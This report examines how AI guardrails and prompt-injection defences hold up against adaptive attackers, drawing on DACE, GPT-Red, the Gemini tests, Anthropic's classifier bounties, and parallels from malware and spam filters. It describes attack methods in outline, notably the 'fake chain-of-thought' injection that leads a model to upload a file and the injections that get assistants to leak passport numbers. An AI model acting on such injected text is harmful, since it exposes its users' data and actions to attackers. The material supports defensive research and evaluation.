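A defender that trains on ever-changing attacks may lose its resistance to the old ones. Yu and colleagues define a statistic for this. Take all the attacks that worked in an earlier round, t₀, and replay exactly the same attacks against the defender from a later round, t. For each attack, subtract its success rate in round t₀ from its success rate in round t. The average of these differences is F(t₀, t):

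F(t₀, t) = average of (success rate in round t − success rate in round t₀)

If F is above a small tolerance, the defender has forgotten. Here are two invented outcomes for three attacks that worked in round 2:

| | Round 2 | Round 8, without forgetting | Round 8, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Attack B | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| Attack C | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 60% | 10% | 80% |
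| F(2, 8) | | −50 points | +20 points |

This definition is lenient because it compares the later defender with one that the attacks had already beaten. Suppose training cuts the attacks' average success rate from 60% in round 2 to 10% in round 5, but the rate climbs back to 50% by round 8. The defender has lost most of what it learned, yet F(2, 8) is −10 points, which does not count as forgetting. Measuring from round 5 gives +40 points. Starting from the round just after a repair is therefore a better way to test whether the repair lasted.

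The choice of attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. If testers try each attack once, keep the ones that work and record their success rate as 100%, an attack that works only half the time will seem to weaken when they repeat it, even if the defender hasn't changed. They can avoid this by running each chosen attack several more times against the old defender.

### A memory that loses confidence

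To prevent forgetting, DACE stores successful attacks in a *replay pool* and mixes some of them with new attacks each time the defender trains. It keeps two counts for each stored attack, s for successes and f for failures, and estimates the chance that the attack would still work as:

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new entry has one success and no failures. Adding 1 to the successes and 2 to the total makes its estimate 2/3, or 67%, rather than 100%. The estimate falls to 2/4, or 50%, after one failure and to 2/5, or 40%, after a second.

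The defender keeps changing, so old results become less informative. DACE therefore multiplies both counts by 0.9 at the start of every round. Suppose an attack has 9 successes and 1 failure, which gives an estimate of 83%. If DACE doesn't replay it for ten rounds, the counts shrink to about 3.1 and 0.35, and the estimate falls to 75%. After 30 rounds it is 57%. Without recent evidence, every estimate drifts towards 50%, which represents complete uncertainty.

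DACE chooses which attacks to replay by *Thompson sampling*. For each attack, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that are plausible given the attack's past successes and failures. It then replays the attacks with the highest draws, rather than those with the highest estimated success rates. An attack with 1 success and no failures has the same estimate, 67%, as one with 9 successes and 4 failures, but its range is wider because it has been tested less. It therefore sometimes draws a high number and gets another test.

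DACE deletes an attack from its pool once the attack's estimate is below 45% and its two counts add up to more than 2, so two failures soon after a single success are enough. This saves training time, but if the defender later loses its resistance to a deleted attack, training won't expose the loss unless the attacker rediscovers the attack. Sangfor's system avoids this risk by keeping examples from every earlier round, but its training set keeps growing.

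DACE also rewards variety, to keep its attacker from getting stuck. It sorts attacks into a grid of 12 subjects and 10 styles and gives a bonus for attacks in cells that have few so far. Late in training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the 120 cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But a measure of how evenly the attacks were spread rose only from 3.38 to 3.46, out of a possible 4.79, so many of the additional cells must have held few attacks. DACE's attacker kept improving, unlike MAGIC's, and by the end it succeeded 68% of the time against the four outside models.

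### Old attackers and outside attackers

Yu and colleagues also tested every version of DACE's attacker against every version of its defender, using requests from HarmBench. Attackers succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against the defender from the same round, and no more than 1.88% of the time against defenders from later rounds. The defender therefore kept its resistance to earlier attackers as the attacks changed but, like TIM, it was still training on old examples. The table alone can't show how much the replay pool contributed.

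Attacks from outside the training loop were much more successful. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, again on HarmBench:

| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no disguise | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 79.1% |

The training helped against every attack, including several absent from the defender's training, and did not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The benefit was smallest for X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over a long conversation. DACE's attacker wrote only single messages, so its grid of subjects and styles included no attacks of this kind. X-Teaming also had ten attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed. After training, 37.5% of its individual attempts succeeded, down from 50.7%.

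Part of the gap between 1.88% and these figures comes from the scoring. The model Qwen3Guard judged the answers during training and apparently also in the comparison of old and new versions, while GPT-4o judged the first four attacks in the table above. On plain requests from HarmBench, the trained defender failed 0.9% of the time when Qwen3Guard judged the answers and 12.2% when GPT-4o did. A defender trained with one judge may learn to satisfy that judge in particular. The improvements in the table are more trustworthy than a comparison between the two sets of figures, because each row uses the same kind of test before and after training.

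### GPT-Red: joint training at a large scale

OpenAI had already used a trained attacker to look for weaknesses in its Atlas browser, and has since trained attacker and defender together on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and specialises in prompt injection. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

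GPT-Red can try an injection on the defender, see what happens and revise it before submitting a final version. It may change only what a real attacker could plausibly control, such as one search result or the text of an email. Attacks that fail an automatic check for these rules earn no reward.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. The team therefore trained it against a *population*, a group of defenders with different weaknesses. In one test, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models and replayed the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. In another experiment, later saved versions of the attacker nearly always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

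The training produced at least one new class of attack. Many AI models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. In a "fake chain-of-thought" attack, the injected text imitates that reasoning. For example, a search result might contain text written as if the model had already concluded that company policy requires it to upload a file. The model treats this as its own earlier reasoning and uploads the file.

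According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper in July, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, and had used earlier versions of the attacker on several previous models. GPT-5.6 is also more capable than GPT-5.1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this training. A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues isolates it better because the defenders all started from the same model. Those that faced a learning attacker became more robust than those that faced a frozen one.

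The published results for GPT-5.6 range from almost perfect to rather poor:

| Test | Share of attacks that succeeded on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, in scenarios from a public competition | under 4% |
| Saved fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| Saved strong attacks, and attacks in unfamiliar settings | 11% to nearly 50% |

These figures differ mainly because the testers chose the attacks differently. The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. It also covers only *direct* injections, which arrive in a chat message and try to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 had trained on many attacks of this type.

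For the last row, Wallace and colleagues chose harder cases. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of programming with software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some examples were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so even a perfect defender might not have reached 100%.

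The choice of which attacks to test can greatly change the measured success rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 5 of them work, a success rate of 0.05%. A tester then collects 100 attacks that had often worked on an older model, and 30 of them work on the new one, a rate of 30%. Both rates could describe the same model. The lower rate is more relevant to an attacker who tries things blindly, and the higher rate to one who starts with attacks that have worked before.

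The held-out tests are the most informative about accumulated adaptation, because GPT-5.6 had trained only on weaker attacks and in other settings. Its resistance still rose during training, and it came to withstand at least half of the attacks in every held-out test. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

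The 0.05% figure is also limited because GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. It could still adjust each attack to GPT-5.6's responses, but it no longer learned from one attack to the next. This made it similar to CODEL's frozen attacker, whose injections left the defender little to learn after three rounds. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist the attacks this particular attacker can produce. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, and OpenAI intends to keep training stronger attackers.

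## Tests by outside attackers

OpenAI made both GPT-Red and the model it tested. Outside testers bring ideas that the developers may not have had, and they can keep changing their attacks until something works. Some compete for prize money and others work for governments.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Suppose the phone company tests every new version of its filter on the same 100 scam texts. If those texts are in the training data, the filter could block all 100 by memorising them. Even if they aren't, always releasing the version with the best score gradually fits the filter to those texts.

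Testing on fresh examples rules out memorisation, but the people who wrote them have never seen this filter at work. A real scammer whose text fails will send a different one. If the filter stops 95% of fresh scam texts, a scammer who sends 20 different ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰), even without learning from the failures. An *adaptive attacker*, who changes the attack in response to how the defence behaves, will usually do better.

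*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences with very good results on fixed tests let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases for each model, all chosen because the model was vulnerable in them, so this figure is not an estimate of everyday risk.

The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker's skill and budget. A low success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak, as with MAGIC's attacker late in its training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, recommends testing defences on a continuing stream of adaptive attacks and adding up the harm over time. Such a test would penalise slow repairs, which a single success rate can't do.

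### Gemini before and after training

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran both kinds of test on its own models. In these tests, a user asks the assistant to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as the user's passport number. Three programs, TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search, searched for instructions that worked across many conversations. The team then tried these instructions on conversations not used in the search. Finding a highly effective instruction against Gemini 2.0 with no defence cost less than $10.

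The team added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. In the fixed test, they replayed attacks developed against the undefended model. In the adaptive test, the programs searched again with the defence in place. These are the success rates of whichever program did best, for the calendar task:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections added to the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
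| Markers running through the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Another model paraphrases the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Filter for improbable strings of text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| The model checks for an attack itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Another model compares the untrusted text with the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Another model compares the user's request with the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

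Six of the eight defences did worse against adaptive attacks. The other two seemed to do better, but Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the search programs too little guidance to find weaknesses that the old attacks had exploited. An attacker can use either kind of attack, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide to how vulnerable a defence is.

Only the last two defences did well in both tests. The warning has a drawback, because a user may want the assistant to send a passport number to someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also think both defences may be suited to this simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action from the assistant.

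None of the eight defences was learning from attacks, but Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on many thousands of successful injections, paired with responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The team first tried 1,799 prompts containing old injections developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts involved five tools that were absent from the training.

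The team then let the three programs search for new attacks on Gemini 2.5:

| Task | Program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tool included in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (tool left out of training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six figures fell from 89% to 42%, so the training did more than teach Gemini to recognise old attacks. But an attacker can choose the best program, and on the calendar task TAP still succeeded almost every time. It also found its best attack in 2,160 queries, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive test, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

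The same three programs had generated the training attacks, so the test doesn't show how well Gemini 2.5 would resist an entirely different kind of attacker. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of a more capable model. Gemini 2.5 is better at following instructions, and Shi and colleagues think this probably made it more likely to follow injected ones too. The training did not noticeably harm its general abilities.

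Combining defences worked best. On the calendar task, the warning alone reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. With the warning added to Gemini 2.5, the rate was 6.2%. Most of this protection came from the warning, a fixed instruction that does not adapt to attacks, and the newer model accounted for the further drop of 4.6 percentage points.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

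Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop an AI model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. In the first generation, one classifier screened the user's prompt and another screened the model's answer as it appeared. They were mainly meant to prevent a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject.

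*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme that paid up to $15,000 per report for jailbreaking a prototype. Participants sent in 113 reports, but no method produced answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. Many of the highest-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading and were less useful than their scores suggested. Willison (2025), a software developer, objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, which work on every question, arguing that a method that works on only some of them also reveals a worrying gap.

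The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for everyday use. An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. The bounty participants never attacked this version, but in automated tests 4.4% of jailbreaks got past it, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers.

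In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a system built to block them. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal, according to its report on the demonstration (2025). An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also deliberately left the system's classifiers unchanged all week, although in live service it could have repaired them after the first success.

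The second generation followed in January 2026:

| | Prototype bounty | Public demonstration | Second-generation bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 | not reported |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Prizes | $95,000 paid in total | $55,000 paid in total | up to $35,000 per report |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | about 44% | not reported | 0.05% |

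*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that further testing found 13 high-risk flaws in the first generation, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these attacks got such answers to all eight. A common weakness was that the output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the question and answer together.

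This made attacks harder but raised the computing cost by half. Anthropic therefore added a cheap first stage that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a small program that reads the protected model's internal state. The four designs compare as follows, with the first generation's computing cost set at 100:

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
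|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the first generation added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as Sharma and colleagues' improved version did, the final version adds less than 1%. Refusals fell by less than the two papers' headline figures of 0.38 points and 0.05% suggest, because the first generation's refusal rate was already 0.073% in this comparison.

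The evidence of better protection is good but not conclusive. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is harder to explain by chance. However, Anthropic also changed the prizes, half of the questions and the protected model between campaigns.

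Even so, this is one of the clearer cases of a defence benefiting from earlier failures. Anthropic removed a weakness that many attacks shared, rather than training the old classifiers on the 13 successful attacks. In the depletion model, blocking a whole family of tactics is worth far more than blocking a single tactic.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and again protected it with classifiers, which pass suspicious requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work produced two jailbreaks that worked on particular simple tasks, but no universal one. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none at all. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government,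 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and a sister model before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Days after the launch, the US government used export controls to force both models out of service because of a jailbreak technique described in an Amazon report. Fable 5 returned nearly three weeks later, on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It adds that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked as a precaution.

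The 99% figure is evidence of ordinary adaptation, since it covers only the technique that prompted the repair. The original safeguards were already strict. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported at the launch that they acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged them almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and described testing them with the question "What is protein?" Anthropic has since worked on the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that harmless and harmful requests can look much the same, because scientists looking for a treatment sometimes have to make the dangerous compound that causes the disease.

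### Weekly rounds with government testers

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse repeatedly from May to August 2025, whereas a single bounty tests a defence at one point in time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

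UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, roughly one a week. Depending on the weakness, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material bypass the safeguards entirely. OpenAI also kept a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, and tested its monitoring system against them. A company can use such a set whenever it changes a defence to check whether the defence still works against known attacks.

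By the end of the test, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many warnings. Outside the test, these would probably have led OpenAI to ban the attacker's account. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but neither organisation published success rates or false-positive rates for each round, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

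In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can operate a computer. CAISI first thought that nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with another attack and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the assistant was using and impersonated the user on websites. CAISI reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

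Response time, though, starts when an attacker first uses a tactic, and these repairs began only after a clear report from an expert. OpenAI had also given UK AISI help that criminals would not get, including access to the monitoring system's reasoning and an exemption from account bans. The cases show that a well-informed company can repair some flaws within a day and make progress over weeks, but not how long it would take to notice a similar attack that nobody reported.

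### Defences that nobody was updating

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat all twelve published defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. However, most of those defences were not being updated. When Le and colleagues introduced Self-Evolving Defense, they wrote that an attacker keeps learning about a fixed defence, which learns nothing about the attacker.

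Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, turn this reply into a theorem. Earlier work had proved that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defence can eventually stop every attack on a finite list if it meets three conditions:

1. In every round, testers have at least some minimum chance, ε, of finding each attack that still works.
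2. The defender successfully repairs every weakness that testers report.
3. No later update undoes an earlier repair.

The chance that a given attack survives t rounds is then at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With N attacks on the list, the chance that at least one survives is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ, so ln(N/p)/ε rounds are enough to reduce that chance to p or less.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and testers have a 1% chance of finding each one in a weekly round. The defender can be 95% sure of having stopped them all after 991 rounds, or about 19 years. If the chance is 10%, 100 rounds are enough, or just under two years. The number of attacks matters much less. With a million attacks and a 1% chance, the defender needs 1,682 rounds.

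The guarantee changes if the list keeps growing, for instance because new features create new openings. Each attack still fails eventually, but there may always be another that works. A company could therefore repair every weakness it hears about and still always be vulnerable.

Real defences may also fail to meet the conditions. Gemini 2.5 had been trained on thousands of successful injections, yet TAP found new ones, so fixing the reported attacks had left many similar ones still working. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents that its developers had improved by exposing it to attacks. When attackers adapted to the finished guard, it reduced the success rate of privacy attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%, but that of another group of attacks only from 53.3% to 43.3%. The reply to Nasr and colleagues is therefore right that testing a fixed defence can't establish how an updated one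 would perform. But updating must still be shown to work against attackers who adapt to each new version.

### When nobody wins the bounty

None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's first bounty claimed the $15,000 prize for a universal jailbreak. Some tried well-known methods that work on unprotected models, but none of those methods produced one. Finding a new method took more skill or time than the participants were able or willing to put in for that sum. That should stop a casual attacker, but a government or a criminal group might put in far more.

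The failure of all 183 active participants is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% per person, or 16 successes among 1,000 similar attackers. If each participant had the same chance of success, p, the probability that all of them would fail is (1 − p)¹⁸³, which is still 5% when p is 1.6%. If just one successful attacker published the method, everyone would have it. In the public demonstration, 339 people produced one universal jailbreak.

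A bounty may also miss the attackers who matter most. The bounty for Anthropic's two-stage design produced no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty result also applies only to the version attacked, at the refusal rate it had then. The prototype had a clean record, but it refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so that record is weak evidence about the far more permissive versions that followed.

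Nasr and colleagues point out that a test of this kind can fail to break a defence but can't prove it robust. A bounty without winners also can't show a company whether its defence is learning. If nobody breaks last year's version or this year's, both score zero and the company can't tell which is better. Partial successes and the hours needed to reach them are more informative, especially if the same people attack both versions and both have the same refusal rate.

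## Records from filters in live service

Bounties and government tests run for a few months at most. Spam filters and malware detectors have faced real attackers for decades, and researchers have kept enough of the old attacks to replay them against filters of different ages. Guardrails for AI models have much shorter records, but the record for Sangfor's guardrail is detailed, with test scores after each of six updates between April and June 2026.

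### Why the date of the test data matters

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the material a filter sorts, so that what the filter learned from old examples no longer fits. According to Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*, spam drifts because products and scams go in and out of fashion and because spammers change their messages to get past filters. Only the second is a reaction to the defence, but either can make an old filter perform worse.

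Drift makes it easy to overestimate how well a filter works. Suppose the phone company shuffles three years of labelled texts, trains a filter on 90% of them and tests it on the other 10%. If the DMV scam began in the third year, some DMV texts will be in the training data and others in the test. The filter will catch the ones in the test because it has trained on others like them, but a filter in service when the scam began would have had no such examples. The company can avoid this by splitting the texts by date, so that it trains the filter on the first two years and tests it on the third.

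Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference for Android malware, meaning harmful phone apps. They took 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and retested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| How the apps were divided | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91 | 83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 76 | 49 |
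| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 58 | 32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts a few members of each family in the training data, which makes the rest easy to recognise. Some of the gap may also come from the amount of training data, since the random split let the detectors train on apps from all three years.

The choice of split also changed which detector looked best. A third detector, based on deep learning, did about as well as Drebin when the data was split at random, but scored 64 to Drebin's 58 when the data was split by date.

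F1 also has the weakness of depending on how common malware is in the test. Pendlebury and colleagues trained a version of Drebin on data that was 90% malware and tested it by date. The same detector, tested on the same malware, scored 45 when malware made up 10% of the test apps and 94 when it made up 90%. They estimate that about 10% of Android apps in circulation are malicious, so 45 is the realistic score.

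### What updates do for a malware detector

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled a much longer record of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The detector that did best at the start had these results:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
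|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, from months left out of training | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The share of missed malware is the most useful column, because F1 also falls when malware is scarcer, as it was in some years of the collection. The detector flagged fewer harmless apps as time passed, so a lower threshold would have recovered some of the missed malware. But most of the decay probably came from the detector getting worse at telling malware from harmless apps. At first, a randomly chosen malicious app scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. That figure averaged 74% in 2016–2017 and 78% in 2018–2025.

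Updating a detector requires labels, and experts often have to examine suspicious programs by hand to provide them. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, looked for ways to manage with fewer. They used 1.5 million Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. Each month, they tested the detector on the new programs and only then used those programs for retraining. These are the average shares of malware caught, with the threshold set so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless programs:

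| Monthly update | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6% |
| The detector labels the 10% of programs it is surest about | 52.1% |
| Experts label a random 10% | 79.0% |
| Experts label the 10% the detector is least sure about | 85.5% |
| Experts label everything | 86.7% |

Labelling the most uncertain tenth of programs worked almost as well as labelling all of them. If the programs arrived evenly over the two years, experts would have to label about 6,250 a month instead of 62,500. With only 1% of programs labelled, however, the filter caught 59.4% of malware when the most uncertain programs were chosen, compared with 67.0% when they were chosen at random. Choosing for variety as well as uncertainty raised this to 69.0%.

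Letting the detector label its own training data was worse than doing nothing. Its mistakes went back into training as correct labels, and when it labelled 80% of the new programs, it caught only 48.1% of malware. Automatic updates therefore still need correct labels from outside the filter.

The 30-point gap between the first and last rows measures accumulated adaptation. Both detectors had the same false-positive rate and faced programs new to them each month, but only one had learned from earlier months. Some of the gap may be artificial, because the data came from two collections assembled differently, and the switch between them would have hurt a detector trained only on the first. Many of the new programs were probably also close variants of old ones. Minnei and colleagues did not score new families separately, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar malware.

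A similar test on Android apps gave smaller differences. The best 10% of labels raised the share caught by the same type of detector from 71.9% to 80.6%, compared with 83.1% for full labelling. But the paper gives overlapping dates for the training and test apps, so the Windows result is safer to rely on. The extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

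### How spammers responded to SpamAssassin

Malware detectors could become less effective over time because malware authors react to them or because phone apps in general are changing. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tried to find out whether spammers were reacting to filters. They ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six versions of SpamAssassin, a free filter, released between 2002 and 2009. SpamAssassin checks each message against hundreds of rules, such as one that looks for misspellings of "Viagra", and each match adds to the message's score.

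The new rules in each version matched the most spam around the year of release and less afterwards, except in the 2009 version, which was too recent to judge. The January 2007 version matched more rules than any other version for over 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of that sent in 2007. Its developers had based it on spam they had already seen, much of which soon disappeared.

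This pattern alone doesn't prove that spammers were reacting to the filter. Rules written to match one year's spam will match less of the next year's if spam changes for unrelated reasons. The history of individual tactics is more informative. Most became rarer after SpamAssassin began to detect them, but there were exceptions. For example, illegal characters in the subject line became more common after SpamAssassin had a rule against them, and declined only after 2008.

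Even apparent successes can be hard to credit to a particular filter. Spammers used to hide words from filters with HTML, the code that formats web pages and emails. Calais Guerra and colleagues credit filters with driving this tactic out, and SpamAssassin added rules against it in June 2004. But the decline had begun at the end of 2003, so those rules can't have started it, although other filters may have.

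Some rules lasted because they detected something spammers were unlikely to change. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a rule that lost its effect very slowly after its release, although anyone could read it. The rule looked for an odd format in the marker that separates the parts of an email, and matched 17.5% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. Spamming software probably produced the marker, so many spammers may not have known it was there. The rule isn't typical, since the post uses it to show that a very successful rule can last.

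Over the five updates in the study, SpamAssassin's developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268, so the total fell from 655 to 475. Only 308 of the original 655 rules survived the first update. Removing a rule that has stopped matching anything keeps a filter fast, but it can also let an old tactic back in. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 version matched best rose again. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed that the 2009 version was weak against an old tactic and returned to it, as the spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game.

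The study counts matching rules rather than the spam that reached people. It also includes no legitimate mail, so it can't show whether later versions were more accurate or only stricter.

### One round of Sangfor's update cycle

Some companies now protect AI models the way antivirus companies protect computers. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe one such system. They believe no known method can prevent every new attack, so their system gathers reports of emerging attacks, turns them into detection updates and releases the updates without interrupting customers' work.

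Sangfor's system automates more of the cycle. The company put the first version of its current guardrail into service on 30 March 2026. It is a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. Since April, Ming and colleagues' system has updated it whenever a new kind of threat has got through.

The software that looks for unfamiliar subjects measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps the conversation if that distance is greater than for 99% of the training examples themselves, then looks for clusters among those it keeps. But Sangfor learns of new subjects mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling help getting through. The paper does not report how many threats the software found first.

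Once staff confirm a threat, they give the system a description of it and at least 30 examples. If the threat is a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, an AI model works out how the disguise changes a sentence. It then makes the same changes to plain requests from a stock of over 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless requests. The disguised harmless requests teach the guardrail that classical Chinese is not itself a sign of harm. RapidResponseBench's harmless examples were ordinary conversations, which can't teach this. If the threat is a new subject, the system writes harmful and harmless requests on that subject that differ only in what the user wants.

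Each round produces about 4,000 examples. After other checks remove mislabelled ones, the current guardrail judges each remaining example eight times. To focus on the guardrail's weaknesses, the system keeps all the examples that the guardrail got wrong at least once or judged with an average confidence of 80% or less, along with some of the easy ones.

The easy examples matter because a guardrail often fails in one direction. The first version caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. With role-play, it caught 97% of harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Most of the difficult examples in a round therefore have the same label, and training on them alone could make the guardrail overcorrect. In a test on gambling, training on only the difficult examples gave an F1 score of 90.1, compared with 98.6 when the system added easy ones.

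The system then trains a new guardrail on the examples kept from every round. If the guardrail scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new examples and tries again. After a second failure, it passes the threat to Sangfor's staff. A guardrail that nearly meets the release standard goes through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false positives.

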